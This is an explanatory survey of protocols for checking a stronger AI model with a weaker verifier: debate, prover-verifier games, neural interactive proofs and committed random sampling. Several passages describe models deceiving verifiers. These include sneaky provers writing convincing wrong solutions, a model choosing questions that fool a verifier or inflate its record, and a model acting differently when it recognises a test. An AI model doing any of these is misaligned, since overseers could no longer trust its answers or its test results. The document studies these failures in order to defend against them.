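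For other kinds of argument, the relevant quantity is what mathematicians call fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total he can manage is

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every set } B \text{ of errors that overturns the conclusion.}$$

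He then draws subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

For example, suppose a conclusion requires one key subclaim and at least two of three supporting ones to be true, and Alice says that all four are true. The key subclaim needs a weight of 1 and each of the others needs ½, for a total of 2.5. Bob therefore draws the key subclaim 40% of the time and each supporting one 20% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 40% chance of drawing a false subclaim. If a conclusion needs every item on a list to be true, ρ is the length of the list. The earlier check of a conference schedule with 100 requirements has a sensitivity of 100, so a limit of 4 would rule it out.

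### The cost of depth

The chance that a debate keeps following an error shrinks with every round. After d rounds, a false top-level claim loses with probability at least ρ^−d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64. To catch a false claim with 95% probability, the debaters would have to repeat the whole debate about 191 times, with up to one human judgement each time. By comparison, checking every branch with 99 subclaims at each level would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million. With six rounds, the number of repeats rises to about 12,300.

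Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask people for judgements and observe the answers. When every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every final question is different, a checker that is right with probability 1−η, for some η below one half, needs at least

$$(1 - 2\eta)\,\rho^d$$

human judgements. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and η = 5%, that is 58. An honest and helpful opponent doesn't reduce this number. Doing better would require some knowledge of how people arrive at their judgements, or arguments with more structure.

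This guarantee is worst-case and holds whatever Alice's strategy, so the same bound applies whether the top-level question came from deployment, the verifier or the stronger model. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, but here he can follow one fixed procedure. He needs to understand how the subclaims combine, which a weaker model might be able to do, but he doesn't need to know which ones are false.

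The source of the questions still affects how often the protocol is useful. An honest Alice can win only if the question has an argument of low sensitivity and she can answer the subclaims correctly. If half the questions in deployment have no such argument, the protocol can't support any answer to that half. A model that proposed its own questions could avoid these and win every debate, and its record would then not show how many questions have no answer it can defend.

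The guarantee also assumes that the human judge is right about the last subclaim. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of the 191 debates about 85% of the time. The judge's error rate must be well below ρ^−d for a single loss to be good evidence that Alice lied.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most theories of debate assume that the debaters already know how the judge decides. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) instead ask how well the debaters can learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. In each round, the environment poses a question, one debater proposes an answer, both present arguments, and the judge rules on whether the debate supports that answer. Nobody reveals the true answers, and the environment can pose the questions in whatever order makes learning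 hardest.

If the judge follows a consistent rule, the debate learning dimension, d, measures how hard that rule is to learn. This d is unrelated to the number of rounds above. Two debaters who cooperate and don't randomise can limit themselves to d wrong answers in total, and no such pair can guarantee fewer. If k of the verdicts are wrong, every learner makes on the order of dk mistakes for some families of judges. A randomised method keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 16dk for any family with a finite dimension.

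Wrong verdicts do much less harm in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after every prediction. With k wrong verdicts, the learner's total number of mistakes is k plus terms that grow more slowly than k. In an example with 100,000 questions, 1,000 wrong verdicts, a dimension of 10 and all unknown constants set to 1, the ordinary learner gets about 1,110 answers wrong (1.1%), while the debate learner gets about 10,000 wrong (10%), even though the judge erred on only 1% of the questions.

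In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the true answer is always "yes" or always "no", and the debaters have to learn which. On every question, one of the four possible combinations of arguments leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Debaters can cope with this and make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the sequence. Now let the judge also be wrong on a random third of the questions, whatever the arguments. The overall share of wrong verdicts is then

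$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

so they carry no information. Over 3k questions, the k additional errors cost the debaters about 1.5k wrong answers.

The agreement theorem of Collina and colleagues holds even when the questions are hostile, because both parties learn the true answer at the end of each day. Here they never learn it, so anyone who can steer the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong can raise k. Sampling the questions at random at least ties k to the judge's ordinary error rate on them. A stronger model that proposed the questions could push k much higher.

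Lechner and colleagues prove these results for debaters who work together. They also construct a single example in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters can get half of all answers wrong even though each minimises its own worst-case regret. The example shows that competition between debaters isn't automatically the best way to learn, but it was built for that purpose, and real models that cooperate might also cooperate in misleading the judge.

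### Which questions the experiments used

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw an image, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing bright pixels to a judge, which saw nothing else. The researchers had trained the judge on randomly selected pixels, but in the debate the two programs chose which pixels it saw.

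| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, lie can change | Honest side wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column is stricter than it looks, because the honest side gets credit for an image only if it beats all nine possible lies. The pixels that two opponents selected evidently helped the judge more than random ones did, especially when the liar couldn't change its claim.

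With six pixels, the judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so nobody could show that a spot was dark where an 8 would have a stroke. A dishonest model that could also pick the images would pick 4s and 5s, and its success rate would be much higher than the 11.1% for images drawn from the whole test set.

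Later experiments moved to text. Many used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge can read only part of it or none. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate didn't help human judges who could look at the story for a short time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that debate did help on the same questions, so the opposite results came from the rules and the people. It attributes the difference to three changes: judges couldn't read the story at all, they could question the debaters, and they decided when the debate ended. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) hid the story from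 the judge entirely and found that training the debaters to win also made the judge more accurate.

These results don't generalise easily to the questions for which people would need debate. A question about a story has a known answer, and a debater can often settle it by quoting a passage. The hidden text gives the debaters more knowledge than the judge, but not greater ability to reason. Such questions seem unlikely to produce a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. Irving made a similar criticism in the discussion of prover–estimator debate. He thought follow-up experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, so researchers hadn't studied the problem in enough detail.

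Jiang and colleagues, whose debates are described in the first section, used only questions on which exactly one of the two models started with the right answer. This leaves out the questions that both models already get right, which may be most of what people ask, so their results can't show how often debate would mislead a judge in ordinary use.

Some developers already use a similar method in training. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. A proof usually fails if any one step is wrong, so it is the sort of argument that stability rules out. If the method works on proofs, it is probably because the critics can find the bad step. Success on proofs would then be weak evidence that the method works on questions where they can't find the flaw.

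Barnes wants future experiments to test whether well-trained judges who study each question in depth reach the right answer with very high reliability. Many existing studies test whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many questions and leaves little time for each. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau proposed a set of questions about whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that, so these questions could test how often stable arguments exist.

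## When should the prover and the verifier learn the question?

In most of the debates described so far, a person with settled ways of judging gives the verdict. A weak verifier that is an AI model has to learn how to judge, and it may learn badly. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies how such a verifier can learn from a stronger model that may be lying. It finds that the result depends on whether the verifier chooses its rule before or after it learns the question, and on which player commits first.

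### The game

The verifier and the stronger model, called the prover, both see a yes/no question. The prover sends one message, and the verifier gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The verifier does better the more probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover does better the more probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the truth. Each player tries to minimise an average loss:

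$$L_{\text{verifier}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log v(y \mid x, m)\big], \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log v(1 \mid x, m)\big].$$

Here x is the question, m the message, y the correct answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and v the verifier's probability. The average is over questions from a fixed distribution.

Suppose each question asks whether some number is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The verifier can divide but can't find factors on its own, so it says yes exactly when the prover sends a factor other than 1 and the number itself. The prover can send 7 for 91, but no message works for 97, which is prime. This rule is complete, because the right message gets any true claim accepted, and sound, because no message gets a false claim accepted.

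Whether training leads to such a rule depends on each player's incentives. A player's strategy is its rule for handling every possible question, which in a neural network means its weights. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing the other will respond with its own best strategy.

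### Eight orderings

Anil and colleagues considered every order in which the prover and verifier can choose their strategies and the question can appear, including cases where the players choose at the same time. They asked whether complete and sound protocols are always equilibria, and whether equilibria are always complete and sound.

| Order of events | Good protocols are equilibria | Equilibria are good protocols | Possible failure |
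|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both players together, question | Yes | Not always | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, question | Not always | Not always | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | Not always | Not always | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | Not always | Not always | Trivial verifier |
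| Question, prover, verifier | Not always | Not always | Trivial verifier |
| Question, both players together | Not always | Not always | Trivial verifier |

Only the first three orderings guarantee that a good protocol is an equilibrium. In all three, the question appears after the verifier has committed to a rule. That isn't sufficient for the guarantee, because the fourth ordering has the same feature.

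The trivial verifier appears when the verifier learns the question before choosing its rule. Suppose the question is about 91, and training rewards the verifier for answering "yes". The verifier can get a perfect score by always saying "yes", without reading the message. It hasn't learned to check anything, so it will also say "yes" to 97.

Flooding the zone means sending messages that contain no useful information, and it can happen when the prover commits first. Suppose half the numbers are composite, and the verifier can't tell which without help. If the prover sends a factor whenever one exists, the verifier learns to say 100% when it gets a factor and 0% when it doesn't. If the prover sends the same useless message every time, the verifier can do no better than 50%. Using logarithms to base 2, the prover's average losses are

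$$\text{factors: } -\tfrac12\log_2 1 - \tfrac12\log_2 0 = \infty, \qquad \text{useless message: } -\tfrac12\log_2 \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1.$$

The prover therefore prefers to tell the verifier nothing.

This preference depends on the logarithm. If the prover's reward were the probability of "yes", both strategies would earn an average of 0.5. If the verifier instead accepted every claim it considered at least 50% likely, the prover would again gain from useless messages, as the prosecutor in the earlier example gained from a less informative investigation.

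The coordination problem can arise when the players choose their strategies at the same time. Suppose the verifier outputs 50% whatever it receives, and the prover always sends the same useless message. The prover gains nothing by switching to factors, because the verifier would ignore them, and the verifier gains nothing by checking for factors, because the prover never sends any. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which the verifier learns nothing from the prover.

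When the verifier commits first, it has to allow for the prover's best response. If it accepted any odd message, for instance, the prover could win as easily with 97 as with 91. The verifier does better with the factor rule, and the prover's best response is then to send a factor whenever one exists. The proof assumes that the rules available to the verifier include a perfect one.

### Testing the verifier after training

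Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the two players alternately and looked for Nash equilibria. For a very small version of the game, they prove that gradient-based training avoids the coordination problem when neither player leads and the prover starts with some chance of sending each permitted message. If the prover leads instead, it ends up sending only useless messages.

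A verifier can be accurate during training without having learned to check anything. It may just rely on a pattern in the prover's messages, such as a particular phrase in false claims. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it, both by continuing to train the prover against it and by searching directly for messages it would accept.

The researchers generated all questions at random. In the first task, the prover sees a single bit and has two messages it can't fake: it can send "1" only if the bit is 1, and "0" only if the bit is 0. In the second task, each image is a 10×10 grid of red and blue squares containing one 3×3 plus sign. The verifier has to determine the colour of the plus but can look at only part of the image, so the prover advises it where to look. The prover always argues for the same colour.

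Verifiers trained in the game still accepted every true claim under both attacks. They also rejected every false claim, except for about 1% on the images when the researchers searched directly for messages. Verifiers trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim. (The paper's tables label these rejection rates "precision", but they are presumably the share of false claims rejected, since a verifier that accepts all true claims can't have zero precision.) The image results come from the best of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance. The reported tests cover only the same two tasks.

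### If the prover picked the question

In all eight orderings, the question comes from a distribution that neither player controls. Anil and colleagues don't analyse what would happen if the prover picked the question, so any claim about that case is an inference from the game.

A verifier that is sound on every question would still be safe if the prover chose the questions. For example, if the verifier accepts only real factors as proof that a number is composite, the prover can't pass off any prime as composite. But the prover could inflate its measured completeness by picking composite numbers that are easy to factor. A perfect record on those numbers would be weak evidence of how many true claims it could prove in ordinary use.

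A verifier that is sound only on typical questions is much less safe. Suppose a false claim can fool it on one question in 10,000. On randomly drawn questions, it will accept such a claim at most 0.01% of the time. If the prover can find that question and pick it, the false claim succeeds every time. Training would barely register the fault. Even if the verifier gave the correct answer a probability of only 1% on that question, its average loss would rise by just

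$$\frac{-\ln 0.01}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00046.$$

At an exact equilibrium with zero loss, the verifier can't have this fault on any question that has some chance of appearing. Real training stops short of an exact equilibrium, and the remaining faults add least to the loss when they are on the rarest questions.

Letting the prover pick questions during training could be worse still. The prover is rewarded when the verifier says "yes", so it could propose only composite numbers. The verifier could then learn to accept everything, and both players would have perfect scores. To prevent this, someone else would have to supply the false claims.

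### A checker that people write

In self-proving models, a design by Amit and colleagues, people write a fixed verifier by hand, so it doesn't need to be trained. The model learns to convince this verifier that each answer is correct. According to Zhang and colleagues, the verifier has to be sound against every prover, but the model's success at convincing it is averaged over a distribution of questions.

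Suppose a model claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and supports this by pointing out that 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the subtraction is right. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. This check is equally reliable for numbers with a hundred digits, even if the model has practised only on numbers below 1,000.

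Like the factor rule, this check would stay sound if a stronger model picked the question. But only a sample of questions from deployment would show how often the model can prove its answers in ordinary use. The design also works only if someone can write the check.

### Average and worst-case losses

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, keep a learned verifier but change what it tries to minimise. Let ℓ(x) be its chance of giving the wrong verdict on question x. Then

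$$L_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\ell(x)], \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_x \ell(x).$$

In the main example, the question is whether a program meets its specification. A few bad programs could reliably fool a verifier with a low average loss, but they could not reliably fool a verifier with a low worst-case loss.

Hammond and Adam-Day also criticise the result of Anil and colleagues for covering only verifiers that never accept a false claim. Theorists consider a small chance of error essential to the power of interactive proofs. Hammond and Adam-Day claim that if the verifier may randomise and sometimes err, an equilibrium of the original game need not be a valid protocol, and a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. They attribute part of this to averaging over questions, because a very common question can give the verifier an overriding reason to get it right at the expense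 of the others.

In their own protocol, the two players exchange several messages and have worst-case losses:

$$L_{\text{verifier}} = L_{\text{worst}}^{\text{true}} + L_{\text{worst}}^{\text{false}}, \qquad L_{\text{prover}} = L_{\text{worst}}^{\text{true}} - L_{\text{worst}}^{\text{false}}.$$

The verifier's objective is to make few errors on both true and false claims, while the prover's is to get the verifier to accept both. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier committing first. "Valid" is a fairly weak standard here, requiring only that the highest chance of rejecting a true claim and the highest chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1.

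Nobody can calculate the worst case over all possible questions from a finite sample. Training on the average works if the worst question in a large sample is about as bad as the worst possible question, and if the rule with the best average is also nearly the best on its worst question. Hammond and Adam-Day note that these conditions don't always hold.

Their alternative adds an adversary that picks the questions. After the verifier and the prover have chosen their strategies, the adversary picks the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier is most likely to err. The equilibria are then the same as with worst-case losses, so a hostile choice of questions during training can protect a weak verifier on every question. This relies on the strong assumption that the adversary can produce any possible question. Unlike a stronger model seeking trust, the adversary gains from every wrong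 verdict, including the rejection of a true claim, so it has no reason to stick to easy questions.

### Graphs and faulty programs

Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments don't include this adversary. The first used 10,000 randomly generated graphs, each with about ten points and some lines between them. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from the labels on their points. With the new protocol, it became nearly perfect on graphs withheld from training. With the single-message protocol of Anil and colleagues, it did not improve. One simple method that works is for the verifier to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. A verifier that can't send messages can't do this, so the problem favoured protocols in which the verifier asks questions.

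The second experiment used coding problems from the APPS benchmark, which includes human-written solutions and tests. For each problem, the researchers took two solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. They kept a faulty program only if it failed at least one test. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier.

Two protocols, one with a single prover and one with two provers that couldn't communicate, raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over that of a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases in which the verifier was wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer such cases than the lone verifier, and the two-prover protocol had the fewest.

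The comparison partly reflects a weakness in the baseline. The lone verifier trained only on examples it had judged correctly, which worsened its initial tendency to reject programs. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the right answers during training, its accuracy rose a lot.

The ten repetitions are also not a worst-case test. They show which programs in the test set reliably fool the verifier, but nobody searched for new ones. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, had inserted the bugs, so the stronger model never argued for a faulty program of its own. A prover that wrote its own faulty program might hide the fault better. Both test sets came from the same sources as the training data.

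### Merlin and Morgana

Another way to catch a verifier's mistakes is to train it with two provers that have opposite aims. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), the verifier, Arthur, classifies an input, such as an image, from a feature that a prover selects. Merlin selects features that help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana selects features that lead him to a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who selected the feature, and he can answer "not sure".

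Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code. Merlin might send a patch of sky from every photograph of a cat and a patch of grass from every photograph of a dog. Arthur would classify the photographs correctly without looking at any animals. Morgana can break this code by sending a patch of sky from a photograph of a dog. Arthur then does better by relying on features that distinguish cats from dogs and saying "not sure" about the rest. Hammond and Adam-Day's version of the rules penalizes him for that answer when the feature comes from Merlin, but not when it comes from Morgana.

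Morgana chooses the feature but not the photograph. Because the losses are averages over photographs, they can be low even if a few rare photographs still fool Arthur, and a model that also picked the photographs could exploit any such cases. Hammond and Adam-Day report that researchers had applied this design only to very simple problems.

### Solutions that a small model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to larger language models and to questions in ordinary language. The questions were grade-school maths problems with known answers, drawn from an existing dataset and 100,000 examples that ChatGPT generated and the researchers validated. The prover writes a full solution, and a much smaller verifier scores how likely it is to be correct.

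A single model plays both a helpful prover, which is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover, which is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. Each round starts by training a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers. The prover then trains against that verifier, which approximates the ordering in which the verifier commits first. The researchers also trained the prover and the verifier on separate sets of problems.

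The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one late example, two friends split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake is calculating 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three and gets $100 per friend instead of $75.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them under three reward rules. After the first round, a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all three attacks, even when the attacks had 8,000 training steps. Two of the attacks worked against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fifth round. Training was unstable with a verifier that had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become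 more robust over the rounds. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they also mention poorly tuned settings as a possible cause.

Here too, writing style could reveal the prover's role. At the end of the first round, a very small model could tell almost perfectly which role had written a solution, so a verifier could have scored well by recognising the sneaky prover's style. By the last round, the same kind of small model did little better than guessing. Under another reward rule, the two styles remained easy to tell apart, and the verifier didn't steadily become more robust. Good accuracy in the game is evidence that the verifier checks solutions only if the true and false ones are written in a similar style.

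### What people could check

Kirchner and colleagues also gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. When a prover was trained only for correct answers, the contractors became slower and less accurate.

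The choice of problems narrows this result. The researchers left out problems on which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round, so the contractors mainly judged problems of middling difficulty for the prover. The study doesn't show whether training helps on problems that the model never solves, where a person may most need a solution that is easy to check. Results from an earlier trial suggest that the sneaky prover also became better at fooling people, but the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected those results.

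Their theorem has a similar gap. It states that completeness and soundness hold at an equilibrium for every question with a non-zero chance of appearing, so it doesn't cover problems outside the training distribution. In the experiments, the attacks changed the solutions but not the kind of problem, and Kirchner and colleagues didn't test the verifier on other subjects. They hope that training on many subjects with known answers would help on subjects without known answers.

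### Separating the answer from the proof

Making solutions checkable reduced the prover's accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee try to avoid it by dividing the work. One model, the solver, trains only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. The faithful version of the translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky version writes convincing proofs of wrong answers. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for making the solution more convincing than average, because a sound verifier should reject even a faithful translation of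 a wrong answer.

They used 16,000 problems from an enlarged grade-school maths dataset, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translator. On 1,024 test problems from the same dataset, the results were:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to Kirchner and colleagues' | 22.3% |

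The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system was almost certain to keep its accuracy. It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. They generally became shorter and better organised, and the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. But Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They also concede that the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

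The division would be useful in an agreement protocol because the solver and the verifier need different tests. A random sample from deployment can show how often the solver is right, but neither that sample nor Kim and Lee's maths test can show that the verifier is sound on rare questions.

A stronger test would let an attacker write both the problem and the false solution. For school maths, a program could often supply the right answer, so researchers could tell when the verifier had made a mistake. They would also need to exclude ambiguous problems. In experiments by Sedoc and colleagues, Haiku's verdicts on Humanity's Last Exam were poor, which is a reason to expect trouble on unfamiliar questions.

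## Can the choice be divided so that neither side controls it?

The verifier and the stronger model can also share the choice of questions. One can propose questions, the other can remove bad ones, and a random draw can decide which of the remaining questions to test. Nobody seems to have tested such a protocol as a whole, but its parts are familiar from statistics and cryptography.

### A random rule fixed in advance

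In the simplest mixed design, the verifier lists possible questions, assigns each a probability, and draws at random from the list before the model has answered anything. It asks the drawn questions whatever the model replies, so the model can't influence which questions it gets. Zhang and colleagues' random checks of a conference schedule work this way, and Anil and colleagues found a related advantage when the verifier commits to how it will judge before the question appears.

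The rule also restrains the verifier. Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of questions and the verifier is trying to reject it. If the verifier could keep asking until it found an error, it would find one within 150 questions 95% of the time. With a fixed list, it has to report any errors along with all the right answers.

The verifier has to keep its draws secret until the test, so nobody else can tell whether it stuck to them. A hash function solves this. It turns a file into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint. The verifier publishes the fingerprint of the file containing its draws before the test, and the file itself afterwards.

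The two parties can make the draw together. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, numbered from 0 to 999. The verifier picks 385, adds a long random string, and publishes the fingerprint of the two combined. Without the string, the model could fingerprint all 1,000 numbers and see which one matched. The model then announces 700, and the verifier reveals 385. The sum is 1,085, so they subtract 1,000 and test question 85. If either party picked its number at random, every question was equally likely. A verifier that disliked the result could refuse to reveal its number, so the rules should count a refusal in the model's favour.

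### Probabilities committed before the draw

A random draw doesn't stop the model from taking more care over the questions it knows are being tested. To prevent that, the model can commit to all its probabilities first:

1. The verifier sends the model the whole list, for example a million questions.
2. The model gives a probability for each and sends back a fingerprint of the complete table.
3. A random draw picks 300 questions.
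4. The model reveals its probabilities for those 300 and proves that they come from the table.
5. The verifier compares them with its own probabilities, or with the right answers where it can find them.

The proof in step 4 uses a hash tree. The model fingerprints each entry, pairs the fingerprints, fingerprints each pair, and repeats until one fingerprint is left. To reveal one entry from a table of a million, it sends that entry and 20 intermediate fingerprints, from which the verifier can recompute the final fingerprint. If the two parties disagree on 1% of the table, 300 draws have about a 5% chance of missing every disagreement, and the model can't raise that chance by changing its answers.

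While the model fills in the table, it cannot distinguish the questions that will be tested from the rest, because nobody has picked them yet. This removes one advantage of recognising a test, provided that the verifier later uses the probabilities in the table. If the model answers afresh in real use, the test only shows how it fills in tables. A fingerprint of the model's weights would be a weaker safeguard, because it proves only that the same model is in use, and that model can still behave differently when it recognises a test.

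The design also can't cover a conversation. The model's reply to a follow-up question depends on what the verifier has just asked, so the table can hold only the opening probabilities.

### A pool from the model and a draw by the verifier

If the verifier can't write a good list of questions, the model can propose a pool of, say, 10,000 questions with its probabilities. The verifier removes unclear questions and duplicates, then tests a random 300 of those that remain. If it finds no disagreement, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the two disagree on at most 1% of the remaining questions.

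The random draw prevents the model from preparing only a few impressive examples for the verifier to generalise from, so the model has to be ready to defend everything it proposes. But it still controls what is in the pool, and a quota for hard questions would only lead it to propose the easiest ones that count as hard.

A safer rule is to let the verifier adopt the model's probabilities only for questions in the pool. A model that proposes only routine questions then earns trust only on those. This rule would be hard to apply, because people rarely ask exactly the same question twice. Somebody would have to decide whether a new question is similar enough to those in the pool, and wrongly deciding that it is would again give the model trust it hasn't earned.

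### A minimum chance for every topic

A topic can go untested because the verifier doesn't think of it, the model doesn't propose it, or users stop asking about it after getting poor answers. To prevent this, the verifier can list the topics, add a category for everything else, and give each category a minimum chance of being selected on every draw. It can assign the remaining probability to the categories where it suspects errors.

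Suppose there are 50 topics with a minimum of 1% each, and the verifier draws 3,000 questions. The minimums use up half the draws, and every topic gets at least 30 questions on average. The verifier is almost certain to cover every topic, but 30 questions without a failure only show that the failure rate on a topic is below about 10%. To show that the rate is below 1% on every topic, the verifier would need about 300 questions without a failure on each, or 15,000 in total.

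The verifier can also avoid needing a list of topics by drawing half of the questions from deployment and picking the other half itself. Every question that occurs in use then has at least half its usual chance of being drawn, even if nobody has named its topic. This means w is at most 2 in the earlier wδ bound. If the parties would disagree on 1% of questions drawn from this mixture, they disagree on at most 2% of those in use. The deployment half still omits tasks that nobody yet gives the model, so the verifier has to add them by hand.

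### Reweighting the results

All of these designs can test some questions more often than they occur in use, which distorts the average. The verifier can correct this if it knows how likely each question was to be chosen for the test.

In the earlier mix of 95% routine questions (gap 0.02) and 5% hard ones (gap 0.40), the mean gap in use is 0.039. Suppose the verifier draws half of its test from the hard questions. The plain average is now 0.21, more than five times too high. Hard questions are ten times as common in the test as in use, so the verifier gives each a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Routine questions get a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimate then returns to the right value:

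$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.40 \;+\; 0.5 \times 1.9 \times 0.02 \;=\; 0.020 + 0.019 \;=\; 0.039.$$

In general, let P(x) be the chance of question x in use, Q(x) its chance in the test and g(x) the gap. With the weight P(x)/Q(x), the chance in the test cancels:

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,g(x) \;=\; \sum_x P(x)\,g(x).$$

Both probabilities have to be right. If hard questions actually make up 10% of use, the true mean gap is 0.058, but the verifier's estimate stays at 0.039.

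If the verifier picks questions by intuition, it can overestimate the average gap even after weighting. Suppose half of the hard questions have a gap of 0.70 and the other half a gap of 0.10. A verifier that is good at guessing where the gap is large takes 90% of its hard questions from the worse half, so their average gap in the test is 0.64 instead of 0.40. With the same weights, the estimate rises to 0.051, and a model that should pass a limit of 0.05 fails. The verifier can't correct for this, because it doesn't know how likely it was to think of each question. It should estimate averages from the random draws alone and use the questions it picked freely to find errors.

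Reweighting also fails for topics that the verifier never samples, because Q(x) is zero and no weight exists. Suppose legal questions with a gap of 0.80 replace some of the routine questions and make up 1% of use, but none of them can enter the test. The true mean gap is 0.0468, but the sampled topics contribute only 0.0388 of it. Since no gap can exceed 1, the verifier can conclude only that the mean lies between 0.0388 and 0.0488.

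Even when the average is right, the weights affect how much the estimate varies between samples. The table shows the typical error with 1,000 questions. The errors for the mean gap are based on an assumed standard deviation in individual gaps of 0.20 on hard questions and 0.02 on routine ones. The last column is for a verifier that instead estimates how often the model is wrong, assuming the model gets 1% of routine questions wrong and every hard question right.

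| Share of hard questions in the test | Weight of a routine question | Typical error, mean gap (true value 0.039) | Typical error, error rate (true value 0.95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in deployment | 1 | 0.003 | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.001 | 0.4 points |
| 99% | 95 | 0.008 | 3.0 points |

Drawing half of the test from hard questions makes the mean gap about three times as precise, because the gaps vary most on those questions. It also makes the test slightly worse at finding mistakes on routine questions. If 99% of the test comes from hard questions, only about ten routine questions remain. About nine times in ten, the model gets all of them right and the estimate is zero, but a single mistake raises it to 9.5%. Giving every topic a minimum chance of selection prevents such extreme results by limiting the weights.

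### Program checking

Reweighting recovers averages, so the verifier can't use it to check whether the model is right about one particular question. For some mathematical problems, the verifier can check this with random questions, no matter who chose the original question.

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed program checking. No general method can decide whether a program always solves a given problem. A checker has the easier task of judging the program on one input at a time, as a problem set from the University of Washington's *CSE 531* explains. The checker must accept if the program is right on every input, and must nearly always reject if the program's answer to the current input is wrong. It may run the program on other inputs to decide.

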